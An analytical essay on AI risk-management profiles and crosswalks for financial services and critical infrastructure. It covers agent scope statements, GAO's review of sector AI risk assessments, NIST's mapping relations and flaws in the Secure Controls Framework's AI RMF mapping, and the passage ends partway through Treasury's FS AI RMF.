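A bank that wants to know what good practice looks like for an AI agent has to infer it from the questions examiners might ask. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators and banks have no shared vocabulary for discussing the risks of agents, and that SR 26-2 made this worse. Mike Hsu knows how supervisors work because he was acting comptroller of the OCC, but he and his coauthors also want banks to adopt the remedy they propose.

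Their remedy is a different way of drawing the boundary. What they call a profile is a record of evidence about one deployed agent, rather than an adapted framework, but its scope statement would be useful in either. For a deployment *D* they write the scope as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Here T is how autonomously the agent acts, from T0 to T4, and O is the setting in which it may work. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls that contain the agent. One of their examples at T2 is an agent that gathers an applicant's credit history, verifies income and fills in a loan application, but waits for a person's approval before each change to the bank's records. If the bank dropped the approvals, the agent would be outside its stated scope and the claim that it is reliable would no longer apply. The same product with read-only access in a test environment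 would need a separate profile, because it can do different things there.

This precision requires a lot of paperwork. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a single platform, and nobody will write 20,000 careful scope statements by hand. Hsu and colleagues propose giving such a platform a baseline profile that limits what any agent on it can do. Each agent's own profile would then inherit those limits. A sector profile could similarly set limits for a class of deployments and require separate treatment only for agents that exceed them.

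### Which actors

A profile can address only the firms that use AI, or it can also address the developers who build it, the vendors who sell it and the regulators who inspect it. CSET recommends recording who may sign off tasks, who may accept a risk, and who is indirectly affected by the system but has no authority over it. It also recommends listing the decision points at each stage of the system's life, with the person accountable at each point and the criteria for moving on.

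Priorities then depend on who is reading and when. CSET illustrates this with three subcategories as a system operator might rank them. In the table below, the stages and the operator's column are CSET's, which it made up as an example, and the developer's column is a further invention:

| Subcategory | Stages | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.2: evaluations protect human subjects and represent the relevant population | Design, evaluation | Low | High |
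| MEASURE 2.3: measure performance in conditions similar to deployment | Evaluation, deployment | Medium | High |
| MEASURE 2.4: monitor the system in production | Deployment, monitoring | High | Medium |

The operator ranks monitoring highest because it runs the system every day and has little influence over evaluations that someone else carried out during design. Its ranking could change at another stage. While the electricity company is still deciding whether to buy the storm-switching system, it might put MEASURE 2.3 first, since a poor result would be a reason not to buy.

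Giving an item low priority for one actor is harmless only if it has high priority for another. If the profile addressed only operators, MEASURE 2.2 would be a low priority for every reader, and possibly nobody would check whether the evaluations represented the people the system affects. Writers can find such gaps by making a table for each actor and comparing the tables row by row.

That is a good argument for addressing developers, but an electricity association can't give orders to a software company. SR 26-2 has the same difficulty with vendors. The agencies acknowledge that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, yet they list understanding the model's design and development data as sound practice. A bank that can't get the data can still test the outputs or refuse to buy the model, but it can't do what the text describes. Duties that the named actor can't carry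 out are one sign that a profile's writers have chosen the wrong actors, and an "owner" column that contains "all stakeholders" is another.

### Whose harm counts

Firms find it easiest to count harm to themselves, since they know their own losses and set their risk tolerance with their own aims in mind. People outside the firm have no say in that tolerance, and their losses can be far larger than the firm's. If the storm-switching system wrongly cuts off a street for a day, the company loses a few dollars in sales per household, but someone on that street who depends on an electric breathing machine could die. Other laws may already protect customers, though, and a profile that repeated those laws would add little.

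SR 26-2 takes a fairly narrow view of harm. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", without saying whose, and their examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and poor decisions. They treat a model as more material if it affects a larger portfolio or helps to manage the bank's own financial risks. A bank may do little more than monitor an immaterial model. It could therefore rank a model that approves hardship loans for 300 customers as immaterial, even though some of those customers would lose their homes without a loan.

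The OCC's framework for newer systems goes further. Its classification factors include the impact on customers and whether anyone can reverse a decision, according to Morrison Foerster. An examiner might therefore rate a chatbot partly by its effect on customers, while the bank rates an older credit model mostly by its effect on the bank itself.

A profile that ranked AI systems by the worst plausible effect of each use would work better than one that gave a whole sector a single rating, because the harm a failure can do varies within sectors as well as between them. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) contrast a bank, where a failed AI model might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where a failure might cut off power or water. They are right that utilities can do more physical harm, but they compare a mild failure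 at a bank with a severe one at a utility, when a bank's AI could also freeze payments and a utility's could just misprint a bill.

A profile that counts too few of a system's effects tends to give the same rank to systems that affect the public very differently. But a small utility can't estimate every distant effect on society, and may guess if the profile requires it to. One workable compromise is to name the groups the firm must always consider, such as patients who use medical equipment at home, and to require a wider analysis only for systems that control something essential.

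### Which risks enter the list

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew up a short list for infrastructure in 2023, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). As GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, it has three categories:

- *Attacks using AI*, for example to trick staff into revealing sensitive information.
- *Attacks targeting AI systems*, for example by manipulating a system so that it damages the infrastructure it supports.
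- *Failures in AI design and implementation*, which cause malfunctions or unintended behaviour.

Such a list is easy to remember and gives agencies a common vocabulary. It also covers ordinary failures, for which the Cyber AI Profile has no focus area. Yet some risks are hard to place. Suppose tired staff start using the storm-switching system to plan maintenance, which it was never built for. Nobody has attacked the system, and it still works as its designers intended. SR 26-2 does cover this kind of case, since the agencies warn that even a sound model can be high-risk if people misapply it. A simple check is to collect past incidents, including failures that spread from one sector to another and some incidents that Pendleton and colleagues would call mild, and see whether each one has a place on the list.

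Hsu and colleagues take the opposite approach and keep their list deliberately short. Their profile records whether an agent operates reliably within its limits, and they state that it does not cover fairness, explainability, data governance, compliance or the adequacy of cybersecurity. A loan agent could therefore satisfy the profile and still discriminate against applicants, but a bank that reads the scope statement will at least know to check for discrimination by other means.

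### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

Listing risks is of limited use unless someone can rank them. GAO tested how well federal agencies did this after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the nine agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. They had 90 days, until 29 January 2024, and submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO compared them with six activities that it took from federal guidance:

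| Activity | Fully addressed | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method of assessment | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks, with threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None of the 17 measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
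| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, and DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses across them. Most also described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one gave any likelihood. Without a likelihood, an agency cannot work out a level of risk, which combines how probable an event is with how much damage it would do. For example, the electricity company might know that a faulty switching system would do far more damage than a faulty billing assistant. Before dividing its budget between them, it would also want to know how often each fails, because the billing assistant could fail every week and the switching system once in a thousand years.

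The gap also affected the remedies. Sixteen assessments listed sensible measures, such as testing, backup systems and switches for turning off a compromised AI system, but none fully showed which measure addressed which risk. One mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming them. A profile writer who relied on these documents would know what AI does in the sector and have a list of sensible measures, but would have no basis for ranking them.

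The agencies blamed the deadline and the lack of data on a fast-changing technology. Both explanations are plausible, and CISA officials said that historical data might stay scarce. But most of the agencies also said they had followed DHS's guidance and template, which left out likelihood, level of risk, and a match between measures and risks. The assessments lacked almost exactly these items. Federal guidance on risk assessment already called for them, so a gap in a single template seems to have carried over into nearly every sector. Comparing the template with that guidance could have revealed the omission before the agencies started work.

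Even with a box for likelihood, officials had so little data that they might have entered guesses, and readers could not have told a guess of one percent from a measurement of one percent. A template could ask for a range and the evidence behind it, and allow "unknown" as an answer, in line with MEASURE 1.1 on risks that nobody can measure.

DHS issued a revised template in August 2024 that asked agencies to match measures to specific uses of AI and included percentages or rankings. GAO found that it still didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk, and in December 2024 recommended that DHS close the remaining gaps quickly and share the result with every agency. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, a few days before those assessments were due.

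GAO still lists the recommendation as open. DHS told GAO that the government had paused work on a related 2024 memorandum on infrastructure security while it reviewed its policy, and that final interagency guidance would not be ready before June 2026. As of February 2026, DHS expected to carry out the recommendation by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first planned.

### NIST's profile for critical infrastructure

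NIST faces all four choices in the profile it announced on 7 April 2026. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a profile for every critical infrastructure sector, covering both office computing and the equipment that runs physical plant. Its eight examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks, autonomous vehicles, and software that helps data centres keep running in an emergency without overloading local utilities.

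The profile is mainly for infrastructure operators. It should help them choose risk-management practices and then explain their requirements to developers and vendors. This is a sensible way to handle the problem of authority, because it doesn't require a water company to do the developer's job. Whether the developer agrees to the requirements will still depend on the contract.

Sheh and Stanley emphasise several "stringent requirements" of infrastructure, three of which come from engineering:

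- *Deterministic behaviour* means that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can then reproduce a fault and repeat a test.
- *Graceful degradation* means that a system under strain gets worse gradually instead of collapsing. In one of the note's examples, it also alerts human supervisors.
- *Fail-safe operation* means that a system which fails ends up in a safe state.

Each needs more work before anyone could check it. A deterministic system can be wrong in the same way every time, and determinism isn't one of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthiness. It is also hard to reconcile with generative AI, which often gives different answers to the same question, yet AI agents come first in the note's list of examples. For robots and vehicles, the note's deterministic component is the fail-safe controller. NIST might therefore accept a model whose output varies as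 long as a deterministic layer limits what it can do, but it will have to state this in the profile.

The requirements for graceful degradation and fail-safe operation can conflict. Graceful degradation keeps an impaired system running, while fail-safe operation may require it to stop, so someone has to decide when one gives way to the other. What counts as safe also depends on the sector. A stopped train is usually safe, but a power line in a storm may have no safe state, because switching it off could cut power to a hospital and leaving it on could start a fire. A profile for all sectors therefore can't define the safe state itself, though it can require operators to define one.

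NIST's *Concept Note* does not say whose harm counts, what level of risk is tolerable or which AI RMF subcategories will have priority. It says the profile will address the framework's characteristics of trustworthiness, but does not mention fairness or privacy. It describes the profile's purpose as giving sectors "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools", and does not say when an operator should decide against using AI. Because the note is a two-page announcement, these omissions do not show that NIST has decided to leave the matters out, but they are worth looking for in the first draft. No draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the note's web page gives 7 April as the date of its last update.

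NIST wants to hear about existing policies and guidance that "need to be reinterpreted to apply meaningfully" to AI in critical infrastructure. In asking, it acknowledges that some texts will not work as written, but reinterpretation can also weaken a text without anyone noticing. Suppose a cybersecurity policy tells staff to install security updates within 30 days. For an AI model in a control room, an update might change the model's behaviour and invalidate months of testing. A faithful reinterpretation would keep the 30-day limit but let staff either install the update or isolate the system from the attack the update prevents. If a careless reinterpretation let them install updates "when operations allow", they might never install them in a busy year.

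## Mapping one document onto another

An electricity company that adopts an AI profile already has cybersecurity controls and safety rules. Its managers will want to know how much of the AI RMF these cover, which a crosswalk is supposed to show.

The main attraction of mapping is that it saves work. The Secure Controls Framework (SCF), a free catalogue of controls, maps more than 262 laws, regulations and frameworks to its own controls. Comparing 262 documents with each other would take 34,191 crosswalks, while comparing each with one catalogue takes 262. A company can then carry out a control once and look up every law it may help with.

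Crosswalks also make it easy to spot outcomes that have no matching control. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that mapping also exposes ambiguous wording and duplicated concepts, which the documents' owners can fix in the next version. They set out NIST's mapping method, which they wrote for cybersecurity and privacy but expect to work for other subjects.

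Many older crosswalks state only that two elements are related. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a row that links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53. The two controls might be equivalent, one might be a prerequisite for the other, or they might merely overlap. A reader who needs to know which still has to study both documents, so the row saves little work.

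### NIST's method

The mapper first writes down a use case, which states who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of element it compares and in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. For the electricity company, the use case might be that compliance staff need to know which of the controls they have already passed also satisfy an AI RMF subcategory. Another use case might be to point engineers to further reading on a topic. A pair of loosely related texts could belong in the engineers' mapping but mislead the compliance staff.

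The mapper next chooses which elements to compare. SP 800-53 has 20 families of controls, and mapping to families is quicker than mapping to individual controls but tells the reader less. The size of the elements also affects how often they match. Under MEASURE 2.6, a system should have regular safety evaluations, remaining risk within tolerance, the ability to fail safely, and metrics that cover things like response times to failures. Few controls will match all four parts, but a mapper who splits them into separate rows can find a match for each, or find that one has none.

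The mapper then gives a rationale, which states in what respect the two texts are similar:

- *Syntactic* compares the words alone. "AI systems should be safe" and "AI systems must be safe" differ by one word, though that word changes their force.
- *Semantic* compares what the texts mean. "Staff" and "employees" might mean the same thing in two documents, or one document might count contractors as staff.
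- *Functional* compares what happens when people carry out the texts. "Lock the control room" and "admit only the operators on duty" are different instructions that produce much the same result.

Finally, the mapper assigns one of five relations from set theory. The first four examples below come from NIST's mapping of its older Cybersecurity Framework, CSF 1.1, to its Privacy Framework:

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
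|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content, though perhaps in different words | Both frameworks have an outcome on managing identities and credentials |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | A: manage and protect physical access to assets. B: manage physical access to data and devices |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | The previous pair with A and B swapped |
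| Intersects with | They overlap, and each has something the other lacks | A: safeguards for critical services. B: safeguards for data processing |
| No relationship | They have nothing in common | A: test backups. B: determine risk tolerance |

The relation between two outcomes can depend on whether the rationale compares their wording (syntactic) or their meaning (semantic). In the first row, the CSF outcome covers "users", the Privacy Framework outcome covers "individuals", and a few words are in a different order, so the two only intersect on a syntactic rationale. On a semantic rationale, they are equal if the two terms mean the same thing in their respective documents, but the CSF outcome is a subset if users are only some of the individuals.

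Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a sample first, asking other experts to review it, and recording the reason for every relation. They also suggest checking pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals relations the mapper missed.

They recommend set relations mainly for similar documents, such as two versions of one standard, where few pairs of elements merely intersect. For documents that differ more, they offer "supportive" relations, which describe how one element helps to achieve another. A control can be *an example of* how to achieve an outcome, *integral to* it, or something that *precedes* it. At the electricity company, the quarterly drill is an example of how to achieve part of MANAGE 2.4, because the company could train its operators in other ways. A working means of disconnection is integral, because nobody can achieve MANAGE 2.4 without one.

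The supportive style also has a relation called *contrary*, for texts that contradict each other. Set relations have no equivalent. A mapper using them might label a policy of installing every update within 30 days and a rule against changing a tested AI model as "intersects", although a company can't always obey both.

### What survives a chain of mappings

Companies often want to combine mappings. The electricity profile might map to the AI RMF, the AI RMF to SCF's catalogue, and the catalogue to an international standard. Whether an element of the profile is related to the element it's eventually linked to in the standard depends on the relation at each step.

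Subset relations chain safely. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. Intersections do not. Let

A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5}, C = {5, 6, 7}

Two provisions in a crosswalk can each overlap with a third and still share nothing with each other. For example, a rule on how operators override a storm-switching system might overlap with a control on operator accounts, because both cover who has authority. The account control might also overlap with a privacy rule on staff records. The crosswalk would then connect the override rule to the privacy rule through the account control, even though the two rules have no content in common.

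The other combinations work out as follows:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | A has that same relation to C |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Intersects | Subset | A and C overlap at least partly |
| Subset | Intersects | Nothing, because A may lie in the part of B outside C |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing, because A and C may be different parts of B |

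The last row matters most for a catalogue like SCF's because it covers two laws that fall within the same broad control. Suppose the laws are A = {1} and C = {2}, and the control is B = {1, 2, 3}, where each number is a requirement. Both laws are subsets of B, but complying with A does not help satisfy C. So although the catalogue's design reduces 34,191 crosswalks to 262, someone who needs to know whether one law covers another still has to compare the two laws. The catalogue helps by suggesting which passages to read.

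### When the subject fits and the duty does not

Even a single subset relation can mislead, because it is unclear whether the sets contain the things a text requires people to do or the topics it covers.

If they contain requirements, a subset is very useful. Write D(X) for everything that text X requires and M(X) for all the organisations that meet X. Then

if D(A) ⊆ D(B), then M(B) ⊆ M(A)

If document B contains every requirement in document A and adds others, any organisation that meets B also meets A, but one that meets A may not meet B. A company that has passed an audit on B can therefore treat A as met.

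If the sets contain topics, meeting the broader text doesn't guarantee meeting the narrower one. Retiring AI systems safely is a topic within risk management, but a company can have a risk-management programme and no plan for retiring its AI. Broad controls are especially prone to this because they often cover a wide subject but require very little. A crosswalk would correctly show AI retirement inside risk management, but the mapping would still fail the test for loss of meaning, because the specific text calls for an action in that company and the broad control does not.

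### The Secure Controls Framework's mapping of the AI RMF

Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) applies NIST's set relations to every category and subcategory of the AI RMF. The relation runs from NIST's outcome to SCF's control, so "subset of" means that the control contains the whole outcome. The rationale is functional throughout. The file has 309 links:

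| Function | Equal | Subset of | Intersects with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 2 | 18 | 109 | 129 |
| MAP | 6 | 3 | 49 | 58 |
| MEASURE | 25 | 0 | 31 | 56 |
| MANAGE | 13 | 3 | 50 | 66 |
| All | 46 | 24 | 239 | 309 |

About 77 percent of the links are "intersects", which Scarfone and colleagues would like mappers to use rarely in this style of mapping. Of the 72 subcategories, 25 have only "intersects" links, including MEASURE 2.6, on safety. None of the 19 GOVERN subcategories is equal to any control. MEASURE has more "equal" links because SCF's AI controls often follow NIST's wording closely. For example, SCF's control AAT-10.2 and MEASURE 2.1 both cover documenting test sets, metrics and tools, and "equal" seems right for that pair.

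The file has no "superset of" or "no relationship" links. Every outcome in the AI RMF has at least one control beside it, so a reader who checks for gaps by looking for blanks will find none. Another Secure Controls Framework mapping, *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-171A* (2026), does record "no relationship" for the words "Determine If:", which introduce a list.

A gap can still exist in an outcome that has several links. GOVERN 1.7 asks for processes to retire AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. SCF links it to five controls, all by "intersects":

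| Control | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| AST-09 | Dispose of or reuse equipment so that nobody can recover information from it |
| AST-30 | When decommissioning a system, move its data to a new system or archive it |
| PRM-07 | Put changes to systems through formal change control |
| SEA-02.3 | Review outdated and unsupported hardware and software |
| TDA-17 | Replace unsupported systems, or justify keeping them |

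Suppose the electricity company retires its storm-switching system after five years. It wipes the servers, archives the data, files the change request and has no outdated software left. But by then, half its operators have never switched lines by hand in a storm. The retirement has increased risk, the outcome GOVERN 1.7 is meant to prevent, yet the company could still pass all five controls. A thorough change-control process might catch the problem, but PRM-07 requires only that the process be formal. Adding more "intersects" links might not help, because they could all overlap with the same part of GOVERN 1.7 and leave the rest uncovered.

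GOVERN 1.3, which ties the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance, has 11 links, ten of them labelled "intersects". One of those ten controls is about defining that tolerance and another is about funding risk management. A company could do both and still give its billing assistant and its storm-switching system the same annual review, because no process connects the tolerance to the amount of work.

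The eleventh link makes GOVERN 1.3 a subset of RSK-01, which asks for mechanisms to facilitate "strategic, operational and tactical risk management controls". This is correct about topics but wrong about duties, since the company with identical annual reviews has such mechanisms and still does not meet GOVERN 1.3. Other subset links are stranger. SCF places GOVERN 3.1, on having diverse teams make decisions about AI risk, inside a control on development and procurement strategies, and GOVERN 4.1, on a safety-first mindset, inside one on personnel security. A company could buy software carefully and vet all its staff without having diverse teams make decisions about AI risk or fostering a safety-first mindset.

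Automatic conversion would make matters worse. Scarfone and colleagues give a rule for turning set relations into supportive ones, under which "subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)". Here, the rule would imply that nobody can achieve RSK-01 without GOVERN 1.3, a claim that is not in RSK-01. They do warn anyone converting a mapping to consider the context in which it was made. The rule leaves out "intersects" because the label does not specify the kind of overlap, so an expert would have to reassess 239 of SCF's 309 links or reduce them to links with no stated relationship type.

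The rating "equal" is also less reliable than it looks. SCF rates MANAGE 2.4 as equal to its control AAT-15.2. The wording is similar, but NIST's outcome requires the means of switching off an AI system to be in place and applied, with responsibilities that people understand. AAT-15.2 requires only mechanisms to define the criteria for switching it off and the responsible parties. The electricity company could satisfy AAT-15.2 with a memo that names the shift supervisor, even if the control room had no working switch.

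Some "equal" links contradict each other. SCF labels both MEASURE 2.2 and MEASURE 3.1 as equal to the control AAT-17, which is about preventing harm by tracking risks. The two outcomes should therefore be equal to each other, but MEASURE 2.2 is about evaluations that involve human subjects and MEASURE 3.1 is about keeping track of emergent risks, so at least one label must be wrong. A program could find every such conflict in a mapping by listing the outcomes labeled equal to the same control, and a person could then read those pairs first.

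SCF may have corrected some of these links since it published version 2026.1 in March. STIG Viewer, a website that displays security rules, already uses version 2026.2.

### What the strength scores mean

SCF also scores the strength of each link from 1 to 10, but this doesn't fully solve the problem with "intersects". NIST IR 8477 has no such score in its set-theory style, and the column is optional in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST Cybesecurity Framework (CSF) version 2.0* (2024).

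In the AI RMF file, every "equal" and "subset of" link scores 10, so the score adds no information beyond the label. Even the doubtful link between safety-first thinking and personnel security gets this score, the highest available. Of the "intersects" links, 147 score 5, 72 score 8, and the remaining 20 score 3.

These scores distinguish some close matches from distant ones. For MEASURE 2.6, the control that scores 8 repeats much of NIST's text, including the part about failing safely, while controls on general assessment and monitoring score 5. But for GOVERN 1.3, the three controls that score 8 cover publishing documentation, operational security and standard operating procedures, while the control on risk tolerance scores only 5. Perhaps the scorer gave more weight to the opening words of GOVERN 1.3, "Processes, procedures, and practices", than to its purpose.

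Scores from different mappers aren't comparable either. The instructions in *strm mapping*, which tell AI assistants how to draft set-theory mappings, use the formula

strength = base score + confidence adjustment + rationale adjustment

The formula's base score is 10 for "equal", 7 for "subset of" and 4 for "intersects with". Medium confidence subtracts 1, low confidence subtracts 2, and a syntactic rationale subtracts 1. A subset link that scores 10 in SCF's file would therefore score at most 7. The formula combines how much two texts overlap with how sure the mapper is. A 6, for example, could be a subset link that the mapper is sure of but that rests on wording alone, or one that rests on meaning but has medium confidence. A score of 5 does not mean "half covered", and two 5s do not add up to full coverage.

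### Frameworks that sort risks differently

SCF at least compares texts that both describe what an organisation should have in place. Mapping gets harder when one document lists harms and the other lists activities. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, map a list of AI risks to 18 external frameworks and find four ways of organising the subject:

- by what can go wrong, as in NIST's generative AI profile and their own taxonomy,
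- by stage of development and use, as in IBM's AI Risk Atlas,
- by the source of the risk, as in China's TC260 framework, and
- by principle, as in the OECD's AI principles.

They place the AI RMF's four functions in the second group, which is debatable because GOVERN applies at every stage. Still, the classification explains why some crosswalks have so many weak links. A single harm, such as a loan model that treats one group worse, can begin in the training data, appear after launch and violate several principles. It therefore takes up one row in the first kind of framework but is split across many rows in the others. For this reason, Galdon Clavell and colleagues map the Chinese framework only by broad category.

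The risk that a system produces worse outcomes for protected groups illustrates the difficulty. It has ten mappings across eight frameworks, nine of them "close", one "broad" and none "exact". One of the close matches is with a control on impact assessments in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The mappers decline to call the two equivalent because the risk is a harm and the control is an activity. For example, a bank can complete its impact assessment and still treat applicants unfairly.

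They are less careful with their other example, personal data leaks. They call this risk an exact match for the control "Prevent PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information), although that too pairs a harm with an activity. They also write that mapping the risk once "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". But only four of the seven matches are exact, and the match with the EU AI Act is "narrow", so a company shouldn't assume that one test result will satisfy all seven.

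Eticas's most useful idea is to check its taxonomy against another organization's list. A table that starts from Eticas's own categories can't reveal a category that Eticas lacks, because the missing category has no row. Eticas also starts from the 12 risks in NIST's generative AI profile and looks for each one in its taxonomy. Seven have direct coverage, four have partial coverage and one, intellectual property, is a gap, which Eticas names rather than filling it with a weak match. The electricity profile's writers could likewise look for each of the 72 subcategories in their profile to find any outcomes they had left out.

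Eticas sells AI audits, as the paper discloses, and its own auditors mapped its taxonomy. They decided what counted as "direct" coverage, and someone else might have sorted the 12 risks differently. Reporting a gap counts in their favour, but the gap largely concerns copyright and patent questions, which they say a system audit cannot measure.

In the wider comparison, Eticas found only weak matches for risks from AI agents in the EU AI Act and the AI RMF, and none in ISO/IEC 42001. A reader of any single framework could miss this gap, and a company that relied on all three would need another source for controls on agents.

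None of these labels records whether a text is binding. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act, argues that most crosswalks match controls but neglect differences in legal status, in whom a text governs and in what counts as a risk. It argues that these differences determine when a mapping "silently fails". For example, two sentences on human oversight could have identical content, and a crosswalk would rightly mark them as equal. But if one is in a law and the other in a voluntary framework, a company that drops the legal requirement may have broken the law, while dropping the voluntary one is a change of policy. A crosswalk could record legal force in one column and who has the duty in another.

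### Mappings drafted by AI

Comparing hundreds of short texts is tedious, but language models can draft the comparison quickly. NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026), released as a draft in August, describes using AI to check an organisation's policies against the CSF's GOVERN function, draft a current profile, and draft a target profile. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that NIST took comments until 15 October.

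For the current profile, NIST's sample prompt instructs the model to use only the attached documents, cite the requirement behind each entry, and say when the documents do not address an outcome. The model should finish with a list of assumptions and missing evidence, including any place where it relied on a written process rather than observed staff practice. These instructions are good for avoiding loss of meaning because a model might otherwise fill gaps with something plausible. NIST provides files from a fictional bank for practice.

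The guide suggests that AI could cut the first draft of a profile "from weeks to hours", but it gives no measurements of the time saved or the drafts' accuracy. It says that qualified people should always review the output. For crosswalks, it advises keeping each element's identifier, context and origin, along with a status such as "proposed" until an expert has validated the mapping. It also suggests comparing several AI tools' results. Disagreement between tools would be a good reason to check a mapping, but agreement is weaker evidence that the mapping is right, because the tools may have learned from the same flawed crosswalks.

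No published study seems to have measured how accurately current language models match controls. The nearest evidence concerns other methods:

- *AppSec Core* (2026) compares two sets of mappings for secure software development with references that NIST and others had published. Mappings curated by hand agreed with an outside reference far better than links based on the similarity of texts. One person made and reviewed the curated mappings, and nobody has measured whether a second would agree.
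- *SMSI* (2026), a paper on automated threat modelling, cites earlier work by Sahu and Speretta, who used word statistics to suggest relevant families of controls in SP 800-53. It concludes that text similarity can support people who tailor controls but can't replace them.
- *AspisAI* (2026) compares seven of its mappings between the CSF and ISO controls with NIST's official references. Four matched exactly. The other three pointed to a different control in the same ISO family, which the paper does not count as genuine errors.

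Seven mappings are too few to estimate a general accuracy rate, and the generous scoring of the last three is questionable. In SP 800-53, managing accounts (AC-2) and separating duties (AC-5) belong to the same family, but a company that does the first may not do the second.

Current language models are far better at interpreting text than the word-matching methods in these studies, so the results are probably a poor guide to how well such models would do. The results do suggest what to test, though. SCF's link between MANAGE 2.4 and AAT-15.2 would make a good test case, because the two texts share most of their important words but differ in whether anyone must be able to switch the system off. A model that labels the pair "equal" would repeat the human mappers' mistake. A fair test would include many such pairs, along with pairs that use different words for the same duty, and experts would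 label them all before seeing the model's answers.

A more basic obstacle for both models and people is that some standards cost money to read. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding tool, includes a crosswalk from its controls to 17 frameworks. It marks the control numbers for the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as unverified, because only secondary summaries were available, and tells readers to check them against their own copy. It also warns that the presence of a control is not evidence that the control works. If someone exports the table to a compliance tool with no column for status, these labels disappear, and readers can't tell an unverified ISO number from one an expert has checked.

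## Writing controls and the evidence for them

A crosswalk can only point to controls that someone has already written. On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), which helps financial firms write theirs. It keeps the functions, categories and subcategories of NIST's AI RMF and adds 230 control objectives under them. These objectives are more specific than NIST's outcomes, but each firm still has to write the controls that achieve them.

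Many organisations contributed to the text. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* credits a committee of financial regulators and an AI group from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, the industry body behind the banks' cybersecurity profile. The committee has 18 federal and state members and the council has more than 70, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), which now maintains the cybersecurity profile, co-wrote the text. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) says that more than 100 financial firms took part and that NIST played a pivotal role. It was written by consultants who contributed to the framework and now sell help with it.

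The firms that would carry out the controls therefore helped write the objectives. They know what is workable in a bank, but they have an interest in keeping the work cheap.

The framework is voluntary. In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen calls it "soft law", which creates no legal obligations but may still influence examiners, auditors and contract negotiations. Yet American Banker describes it as "explicitly mandating" mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. A bank manager who read only the news story could easily think these mechanisms were legally required.

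### What the framework contains

The FS AI RMF has four parts. A questionnaire places the firm in one of four stages of AI adoption. A spreadsheet called the Risk and Control Matrix lists the control objectives, the stages at which each applies, and advice on implementation. It also links each objective to a risk statement and to the NIST trustworthiness characteristic that fits it best. A guidebook explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix, and a reference guide gives examples of controls and evidence.

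KPMG counts the control objectives by function. Dividing by the number of NIST subcategories shows where the writers added most detail:

| Function | NIST subcategories | Control objectives | Average per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
| MAP | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
| MEASURE | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| MANAGE | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |
| All | 72 | 230 | 3.2 |

MEASURE has the most subcategories, but GOVERN has the most control objectives. This may be because a good policy is easier to describe than a good test, especially while experts disagree about how to measure AI risk. The counts don't show how demanding the objectives are, since one objective on testing for bias could take a bank longer to meet than ten on policy.

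A firm doesn't have to deal with all 230 at once. FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the number at each stage, and the descriptions below condense KPMG's:

| Stage | How the firm uses AI | Control objectives | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | For non-critical tasks, with no external-facing use or sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
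| Evolving | To drive some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Autonomously in critical functions, with sensitive data or internal models | 230 | 37 |

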